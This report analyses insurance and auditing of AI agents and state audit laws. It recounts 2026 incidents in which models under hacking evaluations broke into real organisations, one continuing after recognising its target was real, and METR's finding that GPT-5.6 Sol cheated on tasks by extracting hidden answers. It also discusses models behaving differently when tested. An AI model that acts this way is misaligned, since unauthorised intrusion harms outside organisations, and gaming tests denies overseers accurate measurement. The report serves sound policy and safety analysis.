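The model for the anonymous scheme is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports of safety problems and protects the people who make them. Trout and colleagues consider it highly effective. Anonymity makes pricing harder, however, because an insurer that can't tell which vendor a report concerns can't calculate a failure rate from that vendor's failures and usage. The organisation that runs the scheme would have to collect the usage figures too and calculate the rates before removing the names.

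Reinsurers may be in the best position to start pooling claims data. A reinsurer that backs several AI insurers has an interest in all their claims. It could require each insurer to report claims in the same format, along with the number of conversations and any losses below the deductible. Insurers would not have to show their files to competitors.

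## The 2026 test incidents: evaluations that failed or misled

Some of the AI failures that worried insurers most in 2026 happened during tests. While developers were measuring how well their models could break into simulated computer systems, the models broke into real ones. In the same summer, an outside evaluator got three very different scores for one model, depending on how cheating was counted.

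### What the models reached

Developers run these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. They first switch off some of the usual safeguards so that the score reflects what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | Test environment | What the models broke into |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | OpenAI's own | Hugging Face, plus four accounts on other services |
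| July 30 | Anthropic | Irregular's | Three organisations |
| August 4 | OpenAI | Irregular's | One website |
| By August 7 | Meta | Irregular's | One company |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The models had been looking for the answers to a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also copied private test data into a public collection.

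Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs of trouble. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI later asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but only the period from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the May warning and the July 19 alert that led OpenAI to the cause. An insurer deciding whether a policyholder had been careless would want to know about both.

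OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into real organisations. All six involved a test environment from Irregular, a security-testing company. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company. An internal research model compromised a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

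Similar reports from OpenAI and Meta followed within days. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) says that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) reports that Irregular attributed the Meta incident to the fault Anthropic had already disclosed.

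Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Even at that low rate, an evaluator that ran 5,000 simulations for each of ten models would have an 88% chance of at least one breach if the runs were independent. They probably aren't. Four of Anthropic's six runs used the same scenario, so the design of a scenario may matter more than the number of runs.

### Who was responsible

Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that either could have caught the problem by checking the connections or reading the logs. It promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that promise concerns its engineering and doesn't settle who would pay a victim.

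Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one scenario, in which staff invented a company name that happened to match a real website. Irregular says its instructions gave the models the simulated target's addresses. Anthropic says its prompt put no limits on where Claude could look. Both statements may be true, but in a lawsuit each would shift some blame to the other company.

Irregular sells tests to all three developers, so it has an obvious interest in making the problem look small. It calls the disclosures "not materially separate incidents" and gives no total. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. The UK AI Security Institute gave a fuller account of unauthorised actions by models in its own tests that summer. It named the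 models, counted the incidents and reported when it detected them. It said it had found no harm.

### When the test causes the loss

An evaluator testing the bank's customer-service agent doesn't need a model that can hack into servers, but its tests can still do damage. If an attack on the live agent succeeds, the bank sends real refunds. An automated attacker could also go beyond the agent and target the company that processes the bank's payments.

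The contract should therefore state whether the evaluator will use the live agent or a copy, who will confirm that the copy can't reach real accounts, and who can stop the test. Irregular points out that ordinary security monitoring works badly during a hacking test, because the test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. A simpler alarm would go off whenever the test contacted a system outside an agreed list, whether or not the contact looked like an attack.

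Irregular also argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, but Semafor reports that the company has cut off access until it can contain the models better. The bank would lose little realism by doing the same, since a copy of its agent needs only the fee schedule and some invented accounts.

Permission is separate from containment. The bank can allow an attack on its own website, but it can't give permission on behalf of the vendor, the model's developer or the payment company. Nobody had asked for permission from the organisations that Claude broke into. The Record notes that such incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws.

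The evaluator and the bank also have to agree who pays if an outsider suffers a loss. Suppose their contract limits the evaluator's liability to its $21,000 fee, and the test causes the payment company to lose $500,000. The payment company didn't sign the contract, so the limit doesn't bind it. If it sues the evaluator and wins, the evaluator has to find the $500,000.

An evaluator's insurance may not cover attacks its AI agent makes on others. Stewarts, a British law firm, warns in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that a company's cyber policy doesn't automatically cover such attacks. Professional liability insurance generally covers only claims arising from a wrongful act, such as failing to take reasonable steps to contain the agent. Many policies also exclude intentional acts. Stewarts argues that an agent's unexpected attack shouldn't count as intentional on its owner's part, but this argument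 is probably weaker for an evaluator that told the agent to attack something.

The bank's own cyber policy may also not cover records that an evaluator's test accidentally deletes. Cyber policies tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder, and an evaluator has valid credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes a coding agent that also had valid credentials when it deleted a software company's databases in April 2026.

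Another question is whether several losses count as one event. Suppose the evaluator's policy has a deductible of $250,000 and a limit of $2 million, both per event, and one faulty test harms three companies:

| Loss at each company | Insurer pays if this is one event | Insurer pays if these are three events |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2 million | $2.25 million |
| $200,000 | $350,000 | Nothing |

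The evaluator would prefer to count three events if its losses were large and one if they were small, so it should settle the definition of an event before it knows the size of its losses. Irregular's phrase about incidents that are not separate could matter a great deal in a dispute over the number of events.

### How insurers reacted

The incidents have had a limited effect on policy wording. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, from August 2026, reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies, but that insurers were mostly clarifying existing cover. QBE said it would still cover a conventional cyber incident caused by AI. Stewarts likewise expects a victim's policy to apply in many cases, because typical wordings cover unauthorised access regardless of who or what is behind it.

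An article on Mondaq suggests that insurers ask at renewal whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system and what prevents it from reaching systems outside its job. These are sensible questions, but a company could have answered both well and still made Irregular's mistake with the internet connection.

Reuters says the incidents caused no reported damage, but someone still had to pay to investigate the breaches and replace the stolen credentials. Cyber policies often cover these costs, though the bills may have been smaller than the deductibles.

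It is unclear whether any victim has made an insurance claim. By August, neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether any victims were considering legal action. Stewarts' analysis, published online in December, discusses the Hugging Face attack without mentioning a claim.

The developers would struggle to buy enough cover for a much worse incident. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (Hindustan Times). Some in the industry have called for the US government to back these liabilities. Lewin-Smith's company would benefit from a bigger market, but Munich Re's $50 million limit is consistent with his account.

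### One model, three scores

A test can also mislead without harming anyone. In June 2026 METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR uses software tasks, and the model cheated on more of them than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one case it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with the cheating:

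| Cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Neither, and METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR's tasks take a person a day at most, so the highest figure extrapolates far beyond anything METR tested. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

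How an evaluator should count cheating depends on the question the test is meant to answer. Suppose the banking agent receives 100 difficult refund cases. It resolves 40 properly, fails 20, and marks the other 40 "resolved" without sending the money. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards those cases, and 80% if the evaluator counts them as successes. The bank should use 40%, because the other 60 customers have not received their refunds.

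METR wanted to know what the model was capable of, and cheating made that hard to measure. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

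The Hugging Face attack also involved a misunderstanding about scoring. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept looking for a proper solution because they had read that ExploitGym also checks how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained the agents nothing, and the test would apparently have accepted the answers they obtained by cheating.

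A buyer or insurer should ask for the number of suspected cheating attempts and the score under each rule for counting them. It should also ask whether the evaluator was free to publish. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

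### When a model thinks it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and this recognition may change its behaviour. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but METR doesn't report how often this happened or how much it affected the results.

In Anthropic's incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for part of a test. Mythos 5 at first reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and carried on anyway. Six runs are far too few to estimate a rate, and Anthropic cautions against comparing the models on this evidence.

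An evaluator can measure the effect by giving a system the same tasks with and without signs of a test. It might send the banking agent 5,000 questions from customers with names like "Test User 7", then the same questions from customers with ordinary names and account histories. If the agent fails ten times in the first set and 30 times in the second, the obvious test has understated the failure rate by two-thirds. The expected loss would then be $240,000 instead of $80,000, using the other figures from the premium example.

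Evaluation awareness is a more serious problem for the most capable models, because their evaluators want to know whether a model would do something dangerous if it had the chance. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could pass every test. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, since worse tendencies would probably have been visible too. METR says it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR believes ordinary pre-release tests can't rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

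Most of the banking agent's failures don't depend on whether it suspects a test. If the fee schedule is out of date, for example, the agent will quote the wrong fee either way. The bank can also test the agent with real customer questions and compare the result with the failure rate after launch. A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham would give the agent few clues that it is being tested, because the customers are real.

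The refund tool needs more care because an agent that mistakes a real customer for a tester might pay out real money as if it were part of a test. The vendor should remove leftover test labels from the live system. If the vendor later gives the agent more tools and longer tasks, the bank's position will become more like a frontier developer's.

### Many products, few models

An insurer can't tell how many of the products it insures could fail together, even from accurate tests of every one. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models are behind more than 80% of business deployments across the whole market. An insurer's own customers may be more or less concentrated than that, so the insurer has to record which model each customer uses.

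Suppose an insurer covers 150 agents for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs the full amount. The insurer expects 1.5 claims a year. If the failures are independent, it will almost never have ten claims in one year.

Now suppose that 120 of the agents rely on three models, 40 on each, and that their failures come only from faults in those models. Each model has a 1% chance a year of a fault that brings down all 40. Every agent still has a 1% chance of failing, and the insurer still expects an average of 1.5 claims a year. But in about 3% of years it will have at least 40 claims, or $40 million. Testing the agents one at a time could give the same results in both cases.

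Agents built on different models can also share an evaluator. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board about the correlated false confidence this can create. One fault in Irregular's tests affected models from three competing developers.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude accumulation risks they can't currently insure, such as failures by upstream model providers. Some insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It cites an Aon executive who said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for such events.

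This protects the insurer, but it removes cover for the event the vendor can do least about. An insurer could instead limit its total payment for any one model. With a limit of $10 million and 40 claims of $1 million, each vendor would receive $250,000. That is better than nothing, but neither the vendor nor the bank can know beforehand how many others will share the money.

### Which layer failed

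To apply an exclusion for upstream failures, someone must also show that the failure was upstream. Suppose the developer updates its model on Monday, and on Tuesday the bank's agent starts quoting $50 for a $15 replacement card. The vendor blames the update. The developer replies that the vendor's instructions were ambiguous. The bank's fee schedule might also have been badly laid out, and the vendor's output check should have caught the error in any case.

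An investigator could replay the conversation 100 times in each of several configurations, changing one part at a time:

| Model | Vendor's instructions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Original | 0 |
| New | Original | 30 |
| New | Rewritten | 0 |

The failure wouldn't have happened without the update, but clearer instructions would have prevented it. Even an experiment this clean doesn't identify a single cause, so coverage depends on the policy's wording. The insurer will probably refuse to pay if the policy excludes any loss "arising out of" an upstream model, but the vendor has a good case if it excludes only losses caused solely by that model. Stewarts warns policyholders about broad "arising out of" wording, which ISO's generative AI exclusions also use.

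The Opus 4.7 breach is a real example of the same difficulty. Anthropic gave the model false information about internet access, Irregular left the connection open and chose the unlucky name, and the model carried on after recognising that its target was real. Irregular adds that the target lacked several common security measures. Anthropic, which sells the model and so has an interest in the answer, considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

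Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so investigators could at least read what Claude had done. The bank's vendor may not have recorded which model version answered each customer, and the developer may withdraw the old version before anyone can replay the conversation. An insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing records could help the vendor, unless the policy required the vendor to keep them. The vendor should record the configuration used in every conversation and ask the developer how long old versions will stay available.

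## California, Illinois and federal buyers: rules for outside evaluators

The bank's vendor would normally choose and pay the firm that tests its agent. A firm that reports too many failures may lose next year's work, and neither the bank nor the insurer can easily tell whether a clean report is due to a good agent or a lenient evaluator. Three state laws from 2026 set rules for outside evaluators, but all three still let the evaluated company choose and pay them.

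On September 9, California's governor signed AB 1405, which regulates firms that audit AI systems, and SB 813, which lets the state designate some of those firms as especially expert. Illinois's SB 315, from July, requires the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year.

### California's register of auditors

From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test to tell an insurer how often the banking agent misquotes fees probably falls outside that definition, so an unregistered firm could still do most of the work that matters to the insurer.

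To register, an auditor submits its certifications, a list of the laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words and its operating procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It may black out trade secrets. The state publishes the rest with a notice that it doesn't endorse the firm. Unlike Singapore's accreditation scheme, registration doesn't assess a firm's technical skill.

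The rules of conduct are stricter. An auditor must turn down a client if the auditor has a financial, business or employment interest likely to impair its independence, although a reasonable fee doesn't count. It may not evaluate a control that it largely designed or built. This could be a problem for AIUC if a state law ever relied on its certificate, because AIUC helps vendors close gaps before it tests them. An auditor also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, worked for the client on what is being audited.

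People conducting an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The enacted law lets them start the day after the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes for an offer has a reason to be lenient even if nobody mentions a job until the report is signed.

The most useful rule for a buyer is that the audit report must list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in the evidence or access. If the auditor of the banking agent never saw the payment logs, the bank could read that in the report. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require the company to share it, so the bank's contract would need to give it the right to see the report. The auditor must also keep its supporting documents for ten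 years, which could help in a dispute over an old claim.

If licensed accountants follow their profession's own standards and cover the required subjects, the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest, but that experience doesn't give them the skills to test a refund tool by attacking it.

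### Designated verifiers

SB 813 creates a second category, the independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is an auditor that the same state agency has designated as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 1, 2028 to develop the criteria. It must consider an applicant's technical staff and conflicts of interest, and whether the applicant is free from control by the companies it assesses.

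An IVO may charge those companies a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a contract that pays $50,000 for a pass and $20,000 for a fail. The IVO still has an incentive to pass agents, because vendors can choose whether to rehire it. Suppose an IVO charges $50,000 a year whatever it finds, and a vendor keeps it for five years if the agent passes but hires a competitor if the agent fails. The IVO then earns $250,000 from a pass and $50,000 from a fail.

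Each IVO has to report every year on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, but it doesn't have to report how many of its clients passed. A bank therefore couldn't tell an IVO that approves 95% of systems from one that approves 60%, even though the approval rate would be a rough but useful sign of leniency.

The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary. No company has to hire an IVO to develop or use AI in California. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year before the agency's deadline, so vendors may have to wait before they can hire a designated IVO.

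### What a good result is worth in court

Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have given companies a much stronger reason to take part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions, which changed the legal effect of a favourable result twice:

| Version | Effect of a favourable result |
|---|---|
| Early draft | Certification was an affirmative defence, so a developer could use it to defeat a claim |
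| Later draft | Certification created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care |
| Enacted law | An audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit |

Suppose a certified AI model controls a building's heating and causes a fire. Under the early draft, the certificate could have defeated the owner's claim even if the developer had ignored a warning. Under the later draft, the owner would have had to produce evidence that the developer was careless. Under the enacted law, the court can consider the audit and decide how much it proves. The audit could help the developer, but it could also hurt the developer if, for instance, the auditor reported the fault and the developer did nothing. Under SB 813, failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself make anyone liable.

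The two drafts covered only personal injury and property damage, so they wouldn't have protected anyone from a claim over a misquoted bank fee. But their presumption of reasonable care would have meant that fewer claims against certified developers succeeded, so an insurer could have charged those developers less even if their systems were no safer than anyone else's. Developers would also have valued a certificate more and had more reason to seek a lenient certifier. Under the enacted law, an insurer that gives a discount for an audit needs some reason to think that audited systems cause fewer losses.

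### Illinois audits the developer

Illinois's SB 315 applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first audits are due from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

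The audit tests the company's compliance with the framework requirements. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from asking companies to document their processes to asking them to show that the processes work as intended. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), lists what the report has to contain:

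- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed
- the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
- the lead auditor's signature

Illinois's attorney general and its emergency management agency can read the audit reports, and developers must publish a summary. According to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. California's laws don't require a summary or a redacted report.

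None of this certifies a product. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and to have a senior manager approve the results. The auditor finds the test records and signatures, and reports that the developer complied. A vendor then rents the model and builds an agent for a bank, with ambiguous instructions, last year's fee schedule and permission to issue refunds. The auditor has examined none of these. If the vendor tells the bank that the model's developer passed the Illinois audit, the bank learns something about how the developer is run but not how often the agent will misquote a fee.

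MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the law focuses on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. Even for those harms, a favorable audit is weaker evidence than it seems, because each developer writes its own framework. The law specifies the subjects a framework must cover, but a developer that promises little can comply more easily than one that promises more. The audit is also annual, and a developer may release several models in a year.

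The report can be more useful to an insurer than to a bank if many of the insurer's policyholders use one developer's models, because weak internal controls at that developer would increase the insurer's accumulation risk.

Enforcement is limited. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those maximums equal 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and a smaller share for a larger company. Wilson Sonsini points out that private parties can't sue under the law, so a bank couldn't recover money by showing that a developer had broken its framework.

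A federal rule could eventually replace the Illinois audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must list federal requirements that are at least as strict as its own, and meeting those can satisfy the state's rules. In June 2026, two members of Congress released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, under which a federal centre would license IVOs and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. The centre would receive the audit results and could suspend an IVO's licence. This would make IVOs accountable to the centre as well as to their clients, but developers would still choose which IVO to hire.

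### Federal agencies test for themselves

Federal purchasing rules rely more on the buyer than on outside auditors. The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to test products, where practicable, before choosing one, and to write contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring afterwards.

A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires testing before an agency uses a "high-impact" system, roughly one whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The tests must reflect the conditions in which the agency expects to use the system. An agency that can't see the vendor's code or data can put questions to the system and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The first method gives better evidence, because a vendor that runs the test sees the questions in advance.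 Someone who didn't work on the system must review the agency's assessment, but the reviewer can be another agency employee.

Under memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025), agencies must obtain certain documents from vendors of large language models, including an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the vendor built and evaluated the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. The memorandum carries out an executive order against ideological bias in AI, so its requirements focus on truthfulness and neutrality and would do little to reveal a fault in, for example, a refund tool. The documents are also the vendor's own account of its product.

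The General Services Administration, which negotiates standard contracts for other agencies, published a draft AI clause for comment in March 2026. The clause would give the government the right to test a vendor's system. The draft isn't binding, so an agency that wants to run tests has to check that its own contract allows them.

The bank could copy the federal approach by adding a sentence to its contract that lets it test the agent at any time with questions the vendor hasn't seen. The bank would then choose and pay the tester, which removes the vendor's influence, but many other banks might be paying for the same work.

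Trout and colleagues want governments to recognise effective private standards in their purchasing requirements. This would reduce this duplication, but it would also create demand for AIUC-1, which Trout's employer sells. Before recognising a certificate, an agency could test a few certified and uncertified products itself to see whether the certified ones fail less often.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

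The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on their clients comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 industrial plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator. The plants had to submit a pollution audit every year. Normally, each plant chose its auditor and paid a fee the two had agreed on.

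The researchers left about half of the plants under the old system and changed four things for the others:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

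Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Some firms audited plants under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a lack of skill alone can't explain the old system's false reports.

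The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between plants. The plants that had polluted most made the largest cuts. This matters because better reports are of limited use if nobody acts on them.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Without back-checks, auditors paid from a central fund might invent numbers instead of visiting the plant, because they would get the same fee either way.

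### How an insurer could copy it

An insurer could run a similar scheme without waiting for a new law. Suppose 100 vendors of customer-service agents apply for cover, and a test costs $21,000, as in the premium example. The insurer adds the test fee to each application, assigns each vendor at random to one of five qualified evaluators, and pays the evaluators itself. It then has a different firm repeat ten of the tests, chosen at random. The repeats cost $210,000, or $2,100 per vendor, which adds 10% to the cost of testing. An evaluator that tests 20 vendors has about a 90% chance of having at least one of its tests repeated.

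Back-checks should work better for AI agents than for factories in one respect, because the second firm can test exactly the same system. A chimney's emissions change from hour to hour, but an evaluator can keep a copy of the agent and its configuration. If the first firm found two failures in 5,000 conversations and the second found 20 in another 5,000 drawn the same way, a difference that large would very rarely arise by chance.

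The comparison is weaker in other ways. The Gujarat auditors measured known pollutants against government limits, while two honest evaluators of an AI agent may disagree about what counts as a failure. The insurer would have to define failure first. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable firms, but an evaluator that is good at testing text agents may be poor at testing voice agents, so the insurer would have to draw from a separate list for each kind of work.

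The factories also had a regulator that could punish them. An insurer can raise a vendor's premium or refuse cover, but the vendor can go to another insurer. An insurer isn't neutral either, least of all a managing general agent working on commission. If an insurer or agent chose the evaluators, it would have to assign them at random and show the back-checks to the companies that carry the losses.

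Anthropic has proposed something similar for developers of advanced models. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic's 2026 framework suggests government funding or a pooled fund, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. It would also leave evaluators largely free to publish criticism as long as they protected confidential information, a freedom METR didn't have when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic is arguing against its short-term interest, because it would be subject to the same evaluations, but a large developer can also afford the cost of regulation more easily than a small one.

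### Access and skill

Even an honest evaluator can miss a serious fault if it has too little information. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of advanced AI, proposed four "AI assurance levels" that describe how much confidence an audit can support. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. Higher levels need more time and more access to non-public information, and the highest involves continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Nobody yet knows how to do the highest levels well. AVERI recommends the first level as a baseline for developers of advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

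AVERI wrote the levels for large developers, but the same idea would help the bank. An evaluator that can only talk to the agent can't rule out that the vendor supplied a more careful version for the test, while one that can compare the test configuration with the live system's logs could probably detect this. If both evaluators reported a 0.2% failure rate, the bank should trust the second one's figure more.

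A higher level means a more thorough audit, not a safer system, and a thorough audit might conclude that an agent is unsafe. A vendor could easily advertise its audit level as though it were a grade for the system, so the bank should always ask for both the level and the findings.

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) deals more with the evaluators. It identifies poor quality control, a shortage of skills and a lack of access to information as obstacles. The government considered accrediting firms but judged the standards for testing AI too immature, so it chose to start with individual evaluators. It planned for a group of professional bodies and other organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills evaluators need, and guidance on the information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new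 assurance methods.

Certifying individuals first makes sense while firms are young and staff move between them. But a skilled evaluator can't do much if her employer allows two days for a test that needs two weeks, or if the client refuses to show her the logs. Certification of individuals would probably have to come with rules for firms, such as AB 1405's duty to disclose gaps in access.

### Cost, capture and early standards

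Opponents of California's bills argued that there were too few competent auditors. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, professional rules and resources. These groups represent companies that would face audits, but few if any British testing firms have national accreditation either. But the objection is partly circular, because firms have little reason to train auditors until somebody requires audits. MultiState estimates that the first audits under the Illinois law will come roughly a year and a half after its passage, which is little time to train people to check a leading developer's internal controls.

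Registration could also reduce the supply of auditors. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites a Government Operations Agency estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through fees. If the register cost $5 million a year and 100 auditors split that equally, each would pay $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a specialist firm with four employees might stop doing covered audits. The enacted version may cost less to run, and the state could charge small firms less or pay part of the cost itself.

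Capture is harder to prevent. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, and competition between their employers should stop any one company from writing the criteria to suit itself, but it won't stop them from collectively favouring cheap and undemanding audits, which would benefit them all. The state could publish each proposed change to the criteria with the name of the organisation that asked for it.

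The last objection is that lawmakers may set standards before anyone knows which tests predict harm. Until the summer of 2026, SB 813 included a commission that would write a minimum standard and an advanced one. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the commission's seven members couldn't have enough expertise for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field. TechNet, a trade group, warned that companies would face conflicting standards because Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own schemes. The legislature dropped the commission and told the agency to look at existing standards and revise its criteria regularly.

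Leaving the test method open reduces the risk of writing a bad test into law. For example, a 2026 rule that required 5,000 single questions would already miss an agent that gives way on the tenth request in a conversation. But two IVOs could then examine the same banking agent by different methods and both correctly call their work an audit. The safest rules to fix early concern the evaluator's conduct: who pays it, what it could see, what it left out and how long it keeps the evidence.
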